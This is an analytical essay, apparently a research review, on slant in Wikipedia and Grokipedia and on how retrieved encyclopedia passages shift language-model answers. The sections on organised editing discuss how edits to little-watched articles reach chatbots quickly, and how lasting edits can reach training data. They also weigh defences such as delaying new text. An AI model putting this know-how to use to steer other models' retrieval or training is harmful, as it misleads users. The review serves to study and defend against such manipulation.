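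One innocent explanation is that editors choose reliable outlets, and that these happen to have liberal readers. Yang and Colavizza tested this with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, and found no clear pattern. Compared with "mostly factual" outlets, those rated "mixed" were 0.20 more liberal, those rated "high" were 0.09 more liberal, and those rated "very high" were 0.16 more conservative. However, the website's ratings can differ from the editors' own. For example, it rates *The Guardian* "mixed", while Wikipedia's editors consider the paper generally reliable. The test therefore doesn't rule out that editors were following their own standard of reliability.

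The −0.51 also combines the lean of the available press with any lean that editors add by choosing among sources. Johnson, Liou and colleagues want researchers to separate the two. If the reliable outlets on some subject average −0.4 and the citations average −0.5, the editors' choices account for only 0.1 of the lean. Yang and Colavizza did not measure the lean of the available press.

The score also describes an outlet's readers, not the cited article or what the editor took from it. The lean was about the same in articles on science as in those on history and society. Even sports articles leaned liberal, though the result in a match report doesn't depend on who reads the newspaper. Much of the −0.51 therefore probably reflects which newspapers editors habitually use, and is weak evidence about the views in the text.

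### What survives the objections

Johnson, Liou and colleagues object more generally that researchers have no neutral body of knowledge to compare Wikipedia with. A score of zero means equal use of the two parties' language in the phrase index, and an audience that balances around the moderates in the newspaper scores. Neither corresponds to due weight, so if reliable sources favour one side 80/20, an article with a score of zero might be breaking the neutrality rule.

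Four of the five people who wrote the guide work for the Wikimedia Foundation, which would rather not find that its encyclopedia is biased, whereas the Manhattan Institute has reason to welcome Rozado's conclusion. Greenstein, Zhu, Yang and Colavizza were academics with no obvious stake in the result, although Yang and Colavizza hoped to inform Wikimedia's research. Rozado published the labelled paragraphs, so anyone who distrusts the Institute can check them, and the guide's objections don't depend on its authors' employer.

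Greenstein and Zhu's finding holds up best. They found that the wording of early political articles leaned clearly Democratic, but that the overall lean was very small by 2010. The gap in sentiment that Rozado found probably exists too, since a second sample of paragraphs gave similar results, but it is weak evidence that editors wrote unfairly. Yang and Colavizza's result is sound as a description of who reads the outlets that Wikipedia cites.

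These objections matter more for judging Wikipedia's editors than for deciding whether to ground a model in their work. If newspapers are harsher on Republicans, an article that summarizes them faithfully follows the neutrality rule, but a model that retrieves the article still gets the harsher account. If the goal is to give the model representative norms, it matters little whether the lean began with the press or with the editors.

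### Slant in which articles exist

All three methods measure existing text, so they can miss slant caused by missing content. Johnson, Liou and colleagues cite research that attributes most of the topic-level bias in Wikipedia's coverage of American politics to gaps in content rather than to the text of existing articles. Their example is a controversy where notable negative events have articles for one side but not for the other.

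Imagine two parties that have each had ten equally serious scandals. Editors have written neutral articles about nine of the first party's scandals and three of the second's. Every one of the twelve articles could score zero on the phrase index and cite balanced sources. But if a user asks which party is more corrupt, and the retriever picks three of the twelve at random, the chance that all three concern the first party is

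(9/12) × (8/11) × (7/10) ≈ 0.38

The chance that all three concern the second party is less than 0.5%. Checking the wording of the articles would not reveal the problem. Comparing matched pairs of articles would not reveal it either, because the sample includes only subjects that both encyclopedias cover. A researcher would need an independent list of scandals and a way to decide which of them deserved an article.

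### Grokipedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok. Musk had called Wikipedia "Wokepedia", and xAI offered Grokipedia as a more neutral alternative. Grokipedia is therefore a rough test of whether replacing volunteers with a model removes bias.

It is a rough test partly because Grok worked largely from Wikipedia's articles. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that nearly all of the fewer than 900,000 articles in Grokipedia at launch shared a title with a Wikipedia article, and some were exact copies. With other factors held constant, a Wikipedia article in the least-viewed group had a 0.5% chance of appearing in Grokipedia, compared with 83% for one in the most-viewed group. Among the articles that xAI included, Grok was more likely to rewrite those with many references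 and those whose Wikipedia editors had recently reverted each other.

Hadad and colleagues also used a small language model to find praise and controversy in the opening sections of 374 articles. The two encyclopedias mostly praised the same subjects, but Grokipedia's articles on several figures of the American right, including Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth, contained more praise and less controversy.

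Grokipedia also uses different sources from Wikipedia. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found that Grokipedia's articles were longer, had many more citations and cited websites of every level of quality. Some cited conversations with the Grok chatbot. The researchers judged quality partly by Wikipedia's own standards, so their judgments won't convince someone who rejects those standards, and they call lists of source quality rough proxies. Grokipedia has changed since then. In one sample of politicians' biographies, the average length fell from about 15,500 words in the first version to 6,500 in the next.

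That sample comes from Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*. They collected articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world in March 2026 and asked four language models, Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek, to rate each article from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to 2 (strongly biased in favour). The models rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 29.7% of the time.

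The percentages vary widely by model. Claude rated only 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. But all four models, including Grok, which wrote Grokipedia, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. The definition of neutrality in the models' instructions resembled Wikipedia's own, so Vlahos and colleagues removed it and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles. About 86% of the ratings stayed the same. All four models were probably trained on a great deal of Wikipedia, though, and may have learned to treat its style as neutral. Vlahos and colleagues did not check the ratings against human ones.

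They also compared the ratings with experts' scores for each politician's party. Politicians whose party was one standard deviation further to the economic right were rated 0.22 higher on Grokipedia, with no clear difference on Wikipedia. A party's support for LGBT equality raised its politicians' ratings by 0.08 on Wikipedia and lowered them by 0.10 on Grokipedia. Nine such measures of ideology together explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% of the variation in Wikipedia's.

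The most recent comparison, Koch and Posztos's *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026), covers the Wikipedia and Grokipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence, a program estimated the probability that the writer supports conservatives and the probability that the writer supports liberals. Koch and Posztos subtracted the second probability from the first and averaged the result over each biography. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans had a more conservative-sounding biography on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. The average shift was 0.126 for Republicans and almost zero for Democrats.

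For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos could compare the shift with DW-NOMINATE, a score based on votes that runs roughly from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In November 2026 the relationship was

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

A Republican at 0.5 thus moves 0.18 to the right, and a Democrat at −0.5 moves about 0.05 to the left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' ideology and doesn't favour a party. Their equation supports the first claim better than the second, since the Republican moves about four times as far as the Democrat. They found no sign of extra help for Republicans whose races Musk's political action committee had spent money on, but that group included only 27 politicians.

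Like sentiment analysis, the program can't separate describing a view from sharing it. In the biography of Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, Wikipedia says that he signed an abortion law, and Grokipedia adds that he was "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The program rated Wikipedia's sentence as almost certainly not by a supporter of conservatives and Grokipedia's as almost certainly by one, though the added words accurately describe DeWine's position. Koch and Posztos acknowledge this weakness, but they also found, without using a language model, that phrases typical of Republicans in Congress were more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's.

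Replacing Wikipedia's volunteers with an AI model doesn't seem to have removed bias in this case. The most liberal Democrats move further left in Grokipedia, and Grok itself rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia. A reader who thinks Wikipedia is too far left could regard the shift among Republicans as a correction, but that would not explain either of these results. The bias might come from the model, xAI's instructions or the wider choice of sources, and a different company's model might do better.

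People who object to a Grokipedia article also have less power to change it. According to Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) in *Epistemic Substitution*, readers submit requests and Grok reviews them, but the process has changed repeatedly. Koch and Posztos report that Grokipedia stopped reviewing readers' edits around April 2026. By March, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times.

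## Organised editing and machine-written text

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, and AI assistants have increased the incentive to do so. An edit can now reach people who ask a chatbot about the subject, even if they never see the article or the arguments behind it.

Suppose an article about a small charity has 10 readers a day and AI assistants retrieve it for 100 answers a day. A misleading sentence that lasts 60 days reaches 600 readers and up to 6,000 chatbot users. Readers are the most likely to notice the sentence and remove it, so an article with few readers and many chatbot users is an attractive target. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, says that even obscure articles have become targets because chatbots take up new edits quickly. Ross adds that AI has made manipulation easier, since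 promoters no longer need to learn to write in an encyclopedic tone. Human traffic to Wikipedia has fallen by 8% while visits from AI bots have grown, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026).

### Retrieval is fast and training is slow

A system that fetches live pages can repeat an edit almost at once. Beutler Ink's *Researchers pursue link between Wikipedia and AI* gives an anecdote about Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, whose picture in his Wikipedia article was replaced with one of the reporter Maxwell Zeff. Within 48 hours, AI platforms were showing Zeff's picture to people who searched for Spiegel. A system that keeps fetching the live page should also drop the mistake soon after editors fix it.

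An edit takes much longer to reach a model through training than through retrieval, because the developer has to copy the encyclopedia, train a new model and release it. The edit also has to be in the article on the day of the copy. If a developer makes one copy a year on a random day, a sentence that lasts a day has a 1 in 365 chance of being copied, while one that lasts all year is certain to be.

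Someone who wants to influence retrieval can therefore gain from short-lived edits to articles that few people watch, but influencing training usually requires edits that last, and those are mostly edits that follow Wikipedia's rules.

### 125 edits about animal welfare

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose group of volunteers, add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 of the group's edits across 115 articles. All the edits had survived Wikipedia's normal review.

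They used two small models from Meta, with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. To test influence, they wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a restaurant's chicken welfare policy is, and 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has.

| Test | Model | Texts compared | Result for animal welfare | Result for other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
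| TrackStar | Llama 3.1 8B | 36 animal welfare sections and 36 other sections from the same articles | Animal welfare sections were 68% of the five most influential texts | 52%, where chance is 50% |
| MAGIC | Llama 3.2 1B | 118 edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages | Edits were all of the ten most influential texts | 4 to 6 of the ten, where chance is 5 |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.2 1B | The same 236 texts | Perplexity of 8.4 after training on the edits, 12.4 after training on the random passages | 16.1 and 11.4 |

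TrackStar compares the gradients of texts and questions. A text's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters. If a text and a question have similar gradients, learning the text should also help the model predict the question. Brazilek and colleagues call this "retrieval attribution", but it is not RAG, because the model never receives a passage along with a question. The ranking covered only the 72 sections, not all of the model's training data.

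For MAGIC, the researchers trained the model further on the 236 texts, then worked backwards through the training steps to estimate how much worse the model would predict each question if a given text were missing. They repeated this with the texts in five random orders. Each time, the ten most influential texts for animal welfare were all edits.

The fine-tuning test used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words):

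perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A perplexity of 8.4 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8.4 equally likely tokens. Before this training, the model's perplexity on the animal welfare text was 11.9, so learning from the edits lowered it by 29%.

These results are less surprising than they may sound, because a model trained on text about caged hens should get better at predicting such text, and random Wikipedia passages are a weak comparison. As Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge, researchers would need to compare the edits with other people's writing on animal welfare to find out whether the group's own wording matters. The perplexity test may also partly measure memorisation. The paper's summary describes the test text as held out from training, but its methods section describes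 testing the models on the same two sets of texts they trained on.

The study also tested only how well models predict text, not what they say in conversation. A model can get better at predicting a sentence about battery cages without becoming more likely to object to the cages.

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits have already influenced the largest models, but they did not test any of those models. They compare a large model trained on 15 trillion tokens with a small one trained on 1 trillion. They assume that the large model's developer gives Wikipedia triple weight and trains on it three times, which would dilute the edits by a factor of only 15 / (3 × 3), or about 1.7. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate a factor of two to five.

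This calculation assumes that the small model's developer gave Wikipedia no extra weight. If Wikipedia gets the same weight in both cases, the factor is 15 again. A more serious problem is that the MAGIC and perplexity results come from extra training on very few texts. The edits made up half of those texts for MAGIC and all of them for the model that scored 8.4. They would make up less than a millionth of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, even after counting them nine times. The researchers add that news sites and campaigners publish the same facts, which reinforces the edits. That is plausible, but it also means a large model would have learned many of those facts without the edits.

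A follow-up, *Assert, don't describe* (2026), tested how models behave after training and found that evaluative and moralised wording shifted a model's reasoning about animals more than concrete descriptions of the same scenes did. If this also holds for encyclopedia text, the neutrality rule offers some protection by keeping such wording out of Wikipedia's own voice, though advocates can still choose which facts to add.

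Whether this kind of editing is a problem depends on whether it is judged by its effect on single articles or on the whole encyclopedia. *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia* includes a defence of the edits as factual additions that make articles more balanced. This may well be right for a single article, since an article on a farm certification scheme is incomplete if it leaves out documented abuse on certified farms. But people who care most about cheap food or farmers' incomes may have no similar group, in which case the encyclopedia as a whole gives more weight to the cause with better organised volunteers. The researchers disclose ties to animal welfare organisations, and Gnauck belongs to the group whose edits they studied.

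### How a small group took over the Croatian edition

Organised editors can do much more damage when they also control enforcement. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) summarises an assessment by an anonymous outside expert, which the Wikimedia Foundation published in 2021. The group played down the convictions of Croatians for war crimes in the 1990s and wrote favourably about the Nazi puppet state of the Second World War. The group's leader, Kubura, also used sockpuppets, extra accounts that one person runs to look like several people. The Foundation believed the members were friends, sympathisers and political allies, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

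The assessment traces the problem partly to 2003, when separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions began to split off from the Serbo-Croatian one. The languages are mutually intelligible, so editors could choose an edition by its politics. This left the Croatian edition with few people who would object to a nationalist article, and the administrators could block those who did. The articles may therefore have looked settled to an outsider despite being badly biased.

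Editors had begun complaining around 2007, but the group kept control for about nine years. Volunteers banned Kubura from all Wikimedia projects in November 2020, after a public discussion. The Record credits the Foundation with the ban, but *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* attributes the removal of the administrators largely to volunteers. By mid-2021, editors who had left were returning and rewriting articles. The assessment warned that the banned administrators could come back under new names. It recommended that the sister editions choose administrators together and consider merging.

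People who can't take over a Wikipedia edition can copy it and change the copy. In the fork of the Russian Wikipedia, editors had changed 1.75% of the articles, and the text of only 0.96%, according to research covered by The Signpost. A developer who compared 100 random articles with the originals would have about a 38% chance (0.9904¹⁰⁰) of finding no difference in the text.

### Money and state-linked sources

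The Washington Examiner's *Wikipedia donations go toward paying liberal activists to rewrite articles* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation gave about $405,000 in 2024 and 2025 to Art+Feminism, which holds events to write articles about women. The conservative newspaper argues that such groups want to use Wikipedia's influence on AI models. Such a grant is different from a company paying someone to improve its own article, but the Foundation still influences what Wikipedia covers when it decides which groups to fund.

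States can influence articles without employing editors, by running outlets that editors cite. European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* describes a pilot study of four websites tied to Russian intelligence services. The citations alone don't show who added them. Some may come from people working for Russia, and others from careless editors or editors documenting what the websites claim.

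### Model-written text that models retrieve

A language model might write in an article for a news website that most experts now consider smacking a form of violence, even though nobody has surveyed them. A Wikipedia editor might then cite the article, and another model might retrieve the editor's sentence and give a user the claim with a link to Wikipedia. Each step makes the claim seem better supported.

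The early steps of this loop are already common. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contains more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites that the magazine Next had identified as largely AI-generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages that a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Editors who look for sources online will increasingly find AI text.

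A simple calculation shows when the loop could change a model's values. Suppose that a model's answer is a mixture, with weight β on the slant of the retrieved passage and 1 − β on the model's own lean, the slant it shows without retrieval. Suppose also that a share *a* of the passage comes from the same model, with the same slant as its answers. After enough rounds, the weight of the model's own lean in its answers settles at

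(1 − β) / (1 − *a*β)

With β = 0.8, this weight is 20% if the model wrote none of the passage, 20.8% if it wrote 5%, 33% if it wrote half and 100% if it wrote all of it. A small amount of machine-written text spread evenly over the encyclopedia would therefore hardly matter. The danger is greatest for obscure articles, where a model may have written most of the text.

### The 2026 restriction

In November 2025, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline against using language models to create new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025). By early 2026, reports about AI use were overwhelming them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, and on March 20 they extended the ban to any text that a model generates or rewrites for an article.

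Wikipedia's guideline against writing articles with large language models allows two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as it adds no content, and may use one to translate articles from other editions under separate rules. Within a week, editors had narrowed "refinements" to "basic copyedits", judging from the version in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Editors of the German edition had already voted for a comprehensive ban, with almost two-thirds in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

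More than 40 editors took part in the English discussion, and the great majority supported the change. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that Lebleu, who proposed it, was worried about people who paste in a chatbot's text and also about AI agents, which can edit all day and night. That month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others.

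Wales's reasons are mainly about accuracy. He told Thoma (2026), in *Jimmy Wales*, that models make more mistakes on obscure subjects and that their mistakes sound believable. A model may, for instance, get the name of a celebrity's relative wrong, and few readers would notice. In June 2026 he said that newer models invent less but the problem remained "very, very bad". But he expects AI to help editors in other ways, such as alerting them to news they would otherwise miss.

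If models become accurate enough, these reasons will no longer justify a ban. But a model could still affect an article's values by choosing which true facts to include and which to put first. If one company's model wrote thousands of articles, its choices would have far more influence than any single editor's.

Machine-written articles are also much older than chatbots. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that programs generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that one user generated over a million in Egyptian Arabic. The first such program turned American census results into articles. Such text probably contains few moral judgements, but it makes an edition's size a poor guide to how much local people have written.

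### How much machine-written text there is

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two AI detectors on new articles. They set the detectors to flag about 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, so they would know roughly how many false alarms to expect. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives their result as more than 5% of new English articles. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates an effect of about 1% in certain categories of article. The figures may be compatible, because most articles existed before ChatGPT.

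Wiki Education ran Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, on 3,078 articles from its own courses. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram flagged 178 of them (5.8%), none from before ChatGPT's release. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* reports that the flagged share fell from one term to the next after the organisation began to intervene in mid-2025. That is encouraging, but most new editors have no instructor checking their work.

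People can also recognise AI writing, though not reliably enough to depend on. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models judged articles correctly about 90% of the time. If such a person checked 1,000 new articles, 50 of them machine-written, and was equally accurate on both kinds, they would correctly flag 45 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 95 human ones. About two thirds of the accusations would be false. Wikipedia's guideline therefore requires evidence beyond style before anyone penalises an editor.

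### What the defences can stop

Wikipedia's sourcing rules work best against invented facts. Wales describes a new editor of the German edition who cited nonexistent books with ISBNs that an AI tool had made up. Other editors first took the numbers for typing errors, then worked out what had happened. The newcomer apologised and was able to stay.

A real source that doesn't support the sentence is harder to catch. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes how an AI-written passage about a beetle cited real German and French publications that were off topic. The French one was about a different species. Someone had to open both to find out. Ross says current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match a particular claim to a particular source.

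Wikipedia volunteers patrol the site by checking other people's recent edits. How much they check depends on how much time they have, and a few thousand regulars do most of the patrolling. AI could help them. One volunteer has built a tool that checks whether sources support an article's claims, though it still makes mistakes.

Public edit histories let anyone trace a sentence to the account that added it, but they don't show which accounts are working together. Brazilek and colleagues could identify the animal welfare edits because the group gave them its records, but a group that wanted to stay hidden would not share them.

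A developer can add protection by having the system accept a new sentence only after it has stayed in the article for seven days, and drop a sentence as soon as editors remove it. This is better than using week-old pages, which would make the system serve a false sentence for an hour this Tuesday if it was in the article for an hour last Tuesday.

Suppose that editors eventually catch 95 of every 100 misleading edits and never notice the other five. If the number of the 95 still in place halves each day, 95 / 2⁷, or about 0.7, remain after a week. Waiting a week before using new text would therefore stop about 94 of the 100 edits, and waiting a second week would stop less than one more. The wait would also delay accurate news, such as a court ruling, by a week. Dropping sentences as soon as they are removed from Wikipedia also lets a vandal delete accurate ones, although waiting an hour or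 so before each removal takes effect would limit this.

A developer can instead pin an article by choosing a reviewed version and using it until someone reviews another. This could suit articles on moral questions, since most of them don't need daily updates. But the developer would then decide whether an assistant retrieves "Gaza genocide" with its current opening or an earlier one, taking over part of the judgement that retrieval was supposed to leave to Wikipedia's editors.

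Neither method would have kept out the animal welfare edits, which had already survived review, or the Croatian articles, some of which were biased for years. Comparing language editions might work better for detecting a captured one. The Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions do not seem to have been captured in the same way, so a developer who had compared their articles on the Second World War with the Croatian ones could have noticed the problem long before 2020.

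## How retrieved passages change a model's answer

Wikipedia editors balance whole articles, but a retriever returns only a few passages at a time. A fair article can therefore produce a one-sided prompt, and the model may follow it closely, partly or hardly at all. Researchers have measured how slanted text affects answers mostly by giving models text whose slant they controlled.

### Three passages out of ten

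Suppose an article exactly matches the 60/30/10 split on eating meat in the hypothetical country described earlier. Six of its ten passages give the majority view that eating meat is acceptable, three give the view that it depends on how the animals lived, and one gives the view that it is wrong. A retriever then picks three of the ten at random.

There are 120 possible sets of three passages. Only 18 of them (6 × 3 × 1) include all three views, so the prompt covers the full range of opinion 15% of the time. The smallest view is missing from 84 sets, or 70%. In 20 sets, about 17%, all three passages give the majority view.

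Random selection is fair only on average. The smallest view fills 10% of the places over many draws, but in any single prompt it gets either nothing or a third of the space. Even an article that applied due weight perfectly would have this problem.

Real retrievers normally return the same three passages when they search the same corpus for the same question. In one respect this is worse than picking passages at random. If the passage against eating meat ranks fourth, everyone who asks that question misses it, so the errors don't average out across users.

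The wording of the question also affects the ranking. "Is it cruel to eat meat?" is closer to a passage about animal suffering than "Is it normal to eat meat?" is, so users may get passages that fit the assumptions in their questions. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a set of 1,635 yes-or-no questions with 15,058 web documents. To work around the effect of wording, Naphade turned each question into two opposite statements, such as "Vaccines cause autism" and "Vaccines do not cause autism", and searched Google for both. Of the original 1,948 questions, 313 still lacked a usable document on at least one side. A system that searches once, in the user's words, would probably miss a side more often.

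### A linear model of slant

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, studied how bias in retrieved documents combines with a model's own bias. They ran two tests, using questions with acceptable answers on both sides. In the gender test, the model named a man or a woman who fit a description, such as a famous athlete who had broken records. In the political test, it chose between a liberal and a conservative answer to questions such as how gun control affects public safety. The retriever supplied one document per question.

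A document or answer scores −1 if it is male or liberal, 1 if it is female or conservative and 0 if it is neither. The averages over all the questions go into the equation

*R* = *s* · *E* + *L* + *ε*

- *R* is the slant of the model's answers with retrieval.
- *E* is the slant of the documents that the retriever returns, including any slant that comes from the corpus.
- *L* is the model's own lean, measured without retrieval.
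- *s* is the sensitivity, or how far *R* moves when *E* moves by one. At 0 the documents' slant has no effect on the answers, and at 1 it passes into them in full.
- *ε* is an error term for everything else, such as how relevant the documents are.

The results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B went in opposite directions:

| Test | Corpus | Own lean (*L*) | Documents (*E*) | Answers with retrieval (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
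| Gender | Wikipedia passages | −0.52 | −0.25 | −0.62 |
| Politics | Social media, news and congressional newsletters | −0.85 | −0.43 | −0.50 |

Assuming every answer named either a man or a woman, men's share rose from 76% to 81% with retrieval. The liberal lean shrank by about two fifths. The two tests used different questions as well as different corpora, so they don't show that Wikipedia is a worse source than the political documents.

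To test whether the relationship was linear, Kim and colleagues retrained the retriever many times. For each test they selected 20 versions, ranging from strongly slanted one way to strongly slanted the other, and connected each to six models. The slant of the answers rose in a roughly straight line with the slant of the documents. The same happened when they kept the ordinary retriever and changed the balance of a small corpus instead, so at least in this set-up, the contents of a corpus affect the answers.

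### Why a neutral retriever may not be enough

If the retriever is neutral, *E* is zero and the equation becomes *R* = *L* + *ε*, which still includes the model's own lean, *L*. For Llama 8B to give balanced political answers, the documents had to score about 0.40, which means roughly 70% conservative and 30% liberal if every document takes a side.

That figure and the table give two points on the line, enough for a rough estimate of the sensitivity. The answers' slant rises from −0.50 to 0 as the documents' slant rises from −0.43 to 0.40, so the sensitivity is about 0.50 / 0.83, or 0.6. With a neutral retriever, the answers would then have a slant of about −0.24, which is much closer to the middle than the model's own slant of −0.85 but still clearly liberal.

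By the same estimate, the error term seems to matter a great deal, since it has to be about 0.61 to bring −0.85 up to −0.24. The documents leaned liberal and pushed the answers about 0.26 further that way, but the lean still shrank because simply being given a document moved the model towards the middle. Perhaps a model relies less on its own opinions when it has something to read.

A simple weighted average, like the one for machine-written text, predicts a political slant of −0.60 if the documents get a weight of 0.6, which is not far from the actual −0.50. But it can't explain the gender result, because the answers were more male than either the documents or the model's own lean, and a weighted average can't fall outside the values it combines.

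A developer could slant the retriever to cancel out the model's lean, as Kim and colleagues propose. The right slant depends on the model, so a developer who switched models would have to measure it again. For politics, it ranged from −0.22 for Gemma 27B, a Google model with almost no lean of its own, to 0.53 for a small model from Mistral. Aiming for zero lean also suits only a population that splits evenly on the questions.

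### Several passages at once

Most systems retrieve more than one passage. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the equation by giving each place in the list its own sensitivity:

*R* = *w₁E₁* + *w₂E₂* + … + *wₖEₖ* + *L* + *ε*

Here *E₁* is the average slant of the passages in first place and *w₁* is the weight the model gives to that place. Suppose the weights for three passages are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the retriever finds one conservative passage and two liberal ones. With the conservative passage first, the passages contribute 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, which pushes the answer in a conservative direction. With it last, they contribute −0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.5, which pushes the answer in a liberal direction.

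Zhao and colleagues estimated the weights for four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On political questions, Llama and Gemma relied most on early passages, Mistral relied most on early and late ones, and Qwen relied on all of them more evenly. The equation predicted the slant of political answers well for combinations of passages that the researchers had not used to estimate the weights, with an average error of 0.03 to 0.08. It was much less accurate on some of the gender tests with five passages, especially for Gemma.

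Their gender test, one of the clearest demonstrations with Wikipedia text, used a corpus of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia biographies of historical figures. Each question named an occupation and offered a man and a woman who had both worked in it, such as the philosophers Plato and Susanne Langer. About three quarters of the paragraphs in the corpus were about men (a slant of −0.49), compared with about 90% of the retriever's top results (a slant of −0.80).

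Selecting only the best match can turn a small difference in how well biographies match a question into a large gender imbalance in the results. If men's biographies match slightly better for most occupations, a man will come first nearly every time, even though the corpus contains many biographies of women.

Without retrieval, Llama's answers to these questions had almost no slant (−0.07). With one passage, they had exactly the same slant as the retriever's results (−0.80). With five passages, the slant was −0.66, perhaps because the lower-ranked passages included more women. Retrieval could therefore exaggerate Wikipedia's biography gap in the answers users see, even when the model shows little bias without it.

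### Stereotypes and disputed treatments

Other researchers have used text that is much more slanted than an encyclopedia should be. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, collected 64,142 sentences about gender, age, race and religion, many of them in pairs such as "women don't know how to drive" and "men don't know how to drive". They gave models ten sentences at a time from a stereotyped set, an anti-stereotyped set or both.

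The models then answered questions from BBQ, a standard test of social bias. A typical item describes a man and a woman who were late for a meeting and asks which of them was the secretary. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that go against the stereotype.

The stereotyped sentences raised the gender score for all 16 models. It went from 5.2 to 14.5 for GPT-3.5, from 2.1 to 9.7 for OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, and from −0.5 to 12.2 for a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The anti-stereotyped sentences lowered the score for 13 of the 16 models but raised it slightly for o4-mini, so a developer can't rely on adding such text to lower the score.

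The sentences had much less influence when the question itself contained the answer, for instance by saying that the man was taking the notes. Moral questions are usually more like the ambiguous version, since a question like "Is it wrong to eat meat?" doesn't contain its answer. Retrieved text may therefore have more influence on them than on questions with a clear factual answer.

*Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (Salari, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,117 academic articles about COVID-19, some promoting disputed treatments such as hydroxychloroquine and others in line with official health advice. The researchers grouped the articles by words that tend to occur together, labelled each group by its outlook, and chose 30 representative texts. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were given passages from these texts when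 answering questions.

Salari and colleagues found that answers written with retrieved texts resembled the outlook of those texts more than answers written without them did. The resemblance grew when the prompt also described that outlook and told the model to reflect it. These results are weaker evidence than they seem because the study measured resemblance by comparing vocabulary and embeddings, and opposite claims can share most of their words, as "hydroxychloroquine reduces deaths" and "hydroxychloroquine does not reduce deaths" do. The ordinary prompt also told models to use only the passages, so some resemblance was inevitable.

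### Order and repetition

GroupQA is closer to ordinary retrieval, because its documents come from real web searches and support both answers. The average question has 4.5 documents supporting "yes" and 4.7 supporting "no". Naphade tested four models in the most detail, from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to Llama 3.1 70B.

The order of the documents had a small effect. When the two sides had equal evidence, Llama 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the supporting documents came first instead of last.

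Repetition mattered more. Naphade gave each model documents that all opposed its original answer. In one version they were independent, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single document.

| Model | Changed its answer with independent documents | Changed its answer with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
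| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Ten paraphrases of one document persuaded every model more often than ten independent documents did, although the independent documents should be better evidence. With only one or two documents, independent ones persuaded Llama more often. They also kept more of their effect on Llama when the prompt already contained a document on each side.

Wikipedia is repetitive by design. An article's introduction summarises the sections below it, and related articles often restate the same points. A retriever that returns an introduction, the section it summarises and a paragraph from a related article may give the model the same claim three times. Removing near-duplicates would help, as Naphade suggests, and so would retrieving a passage that contradicts the claim.

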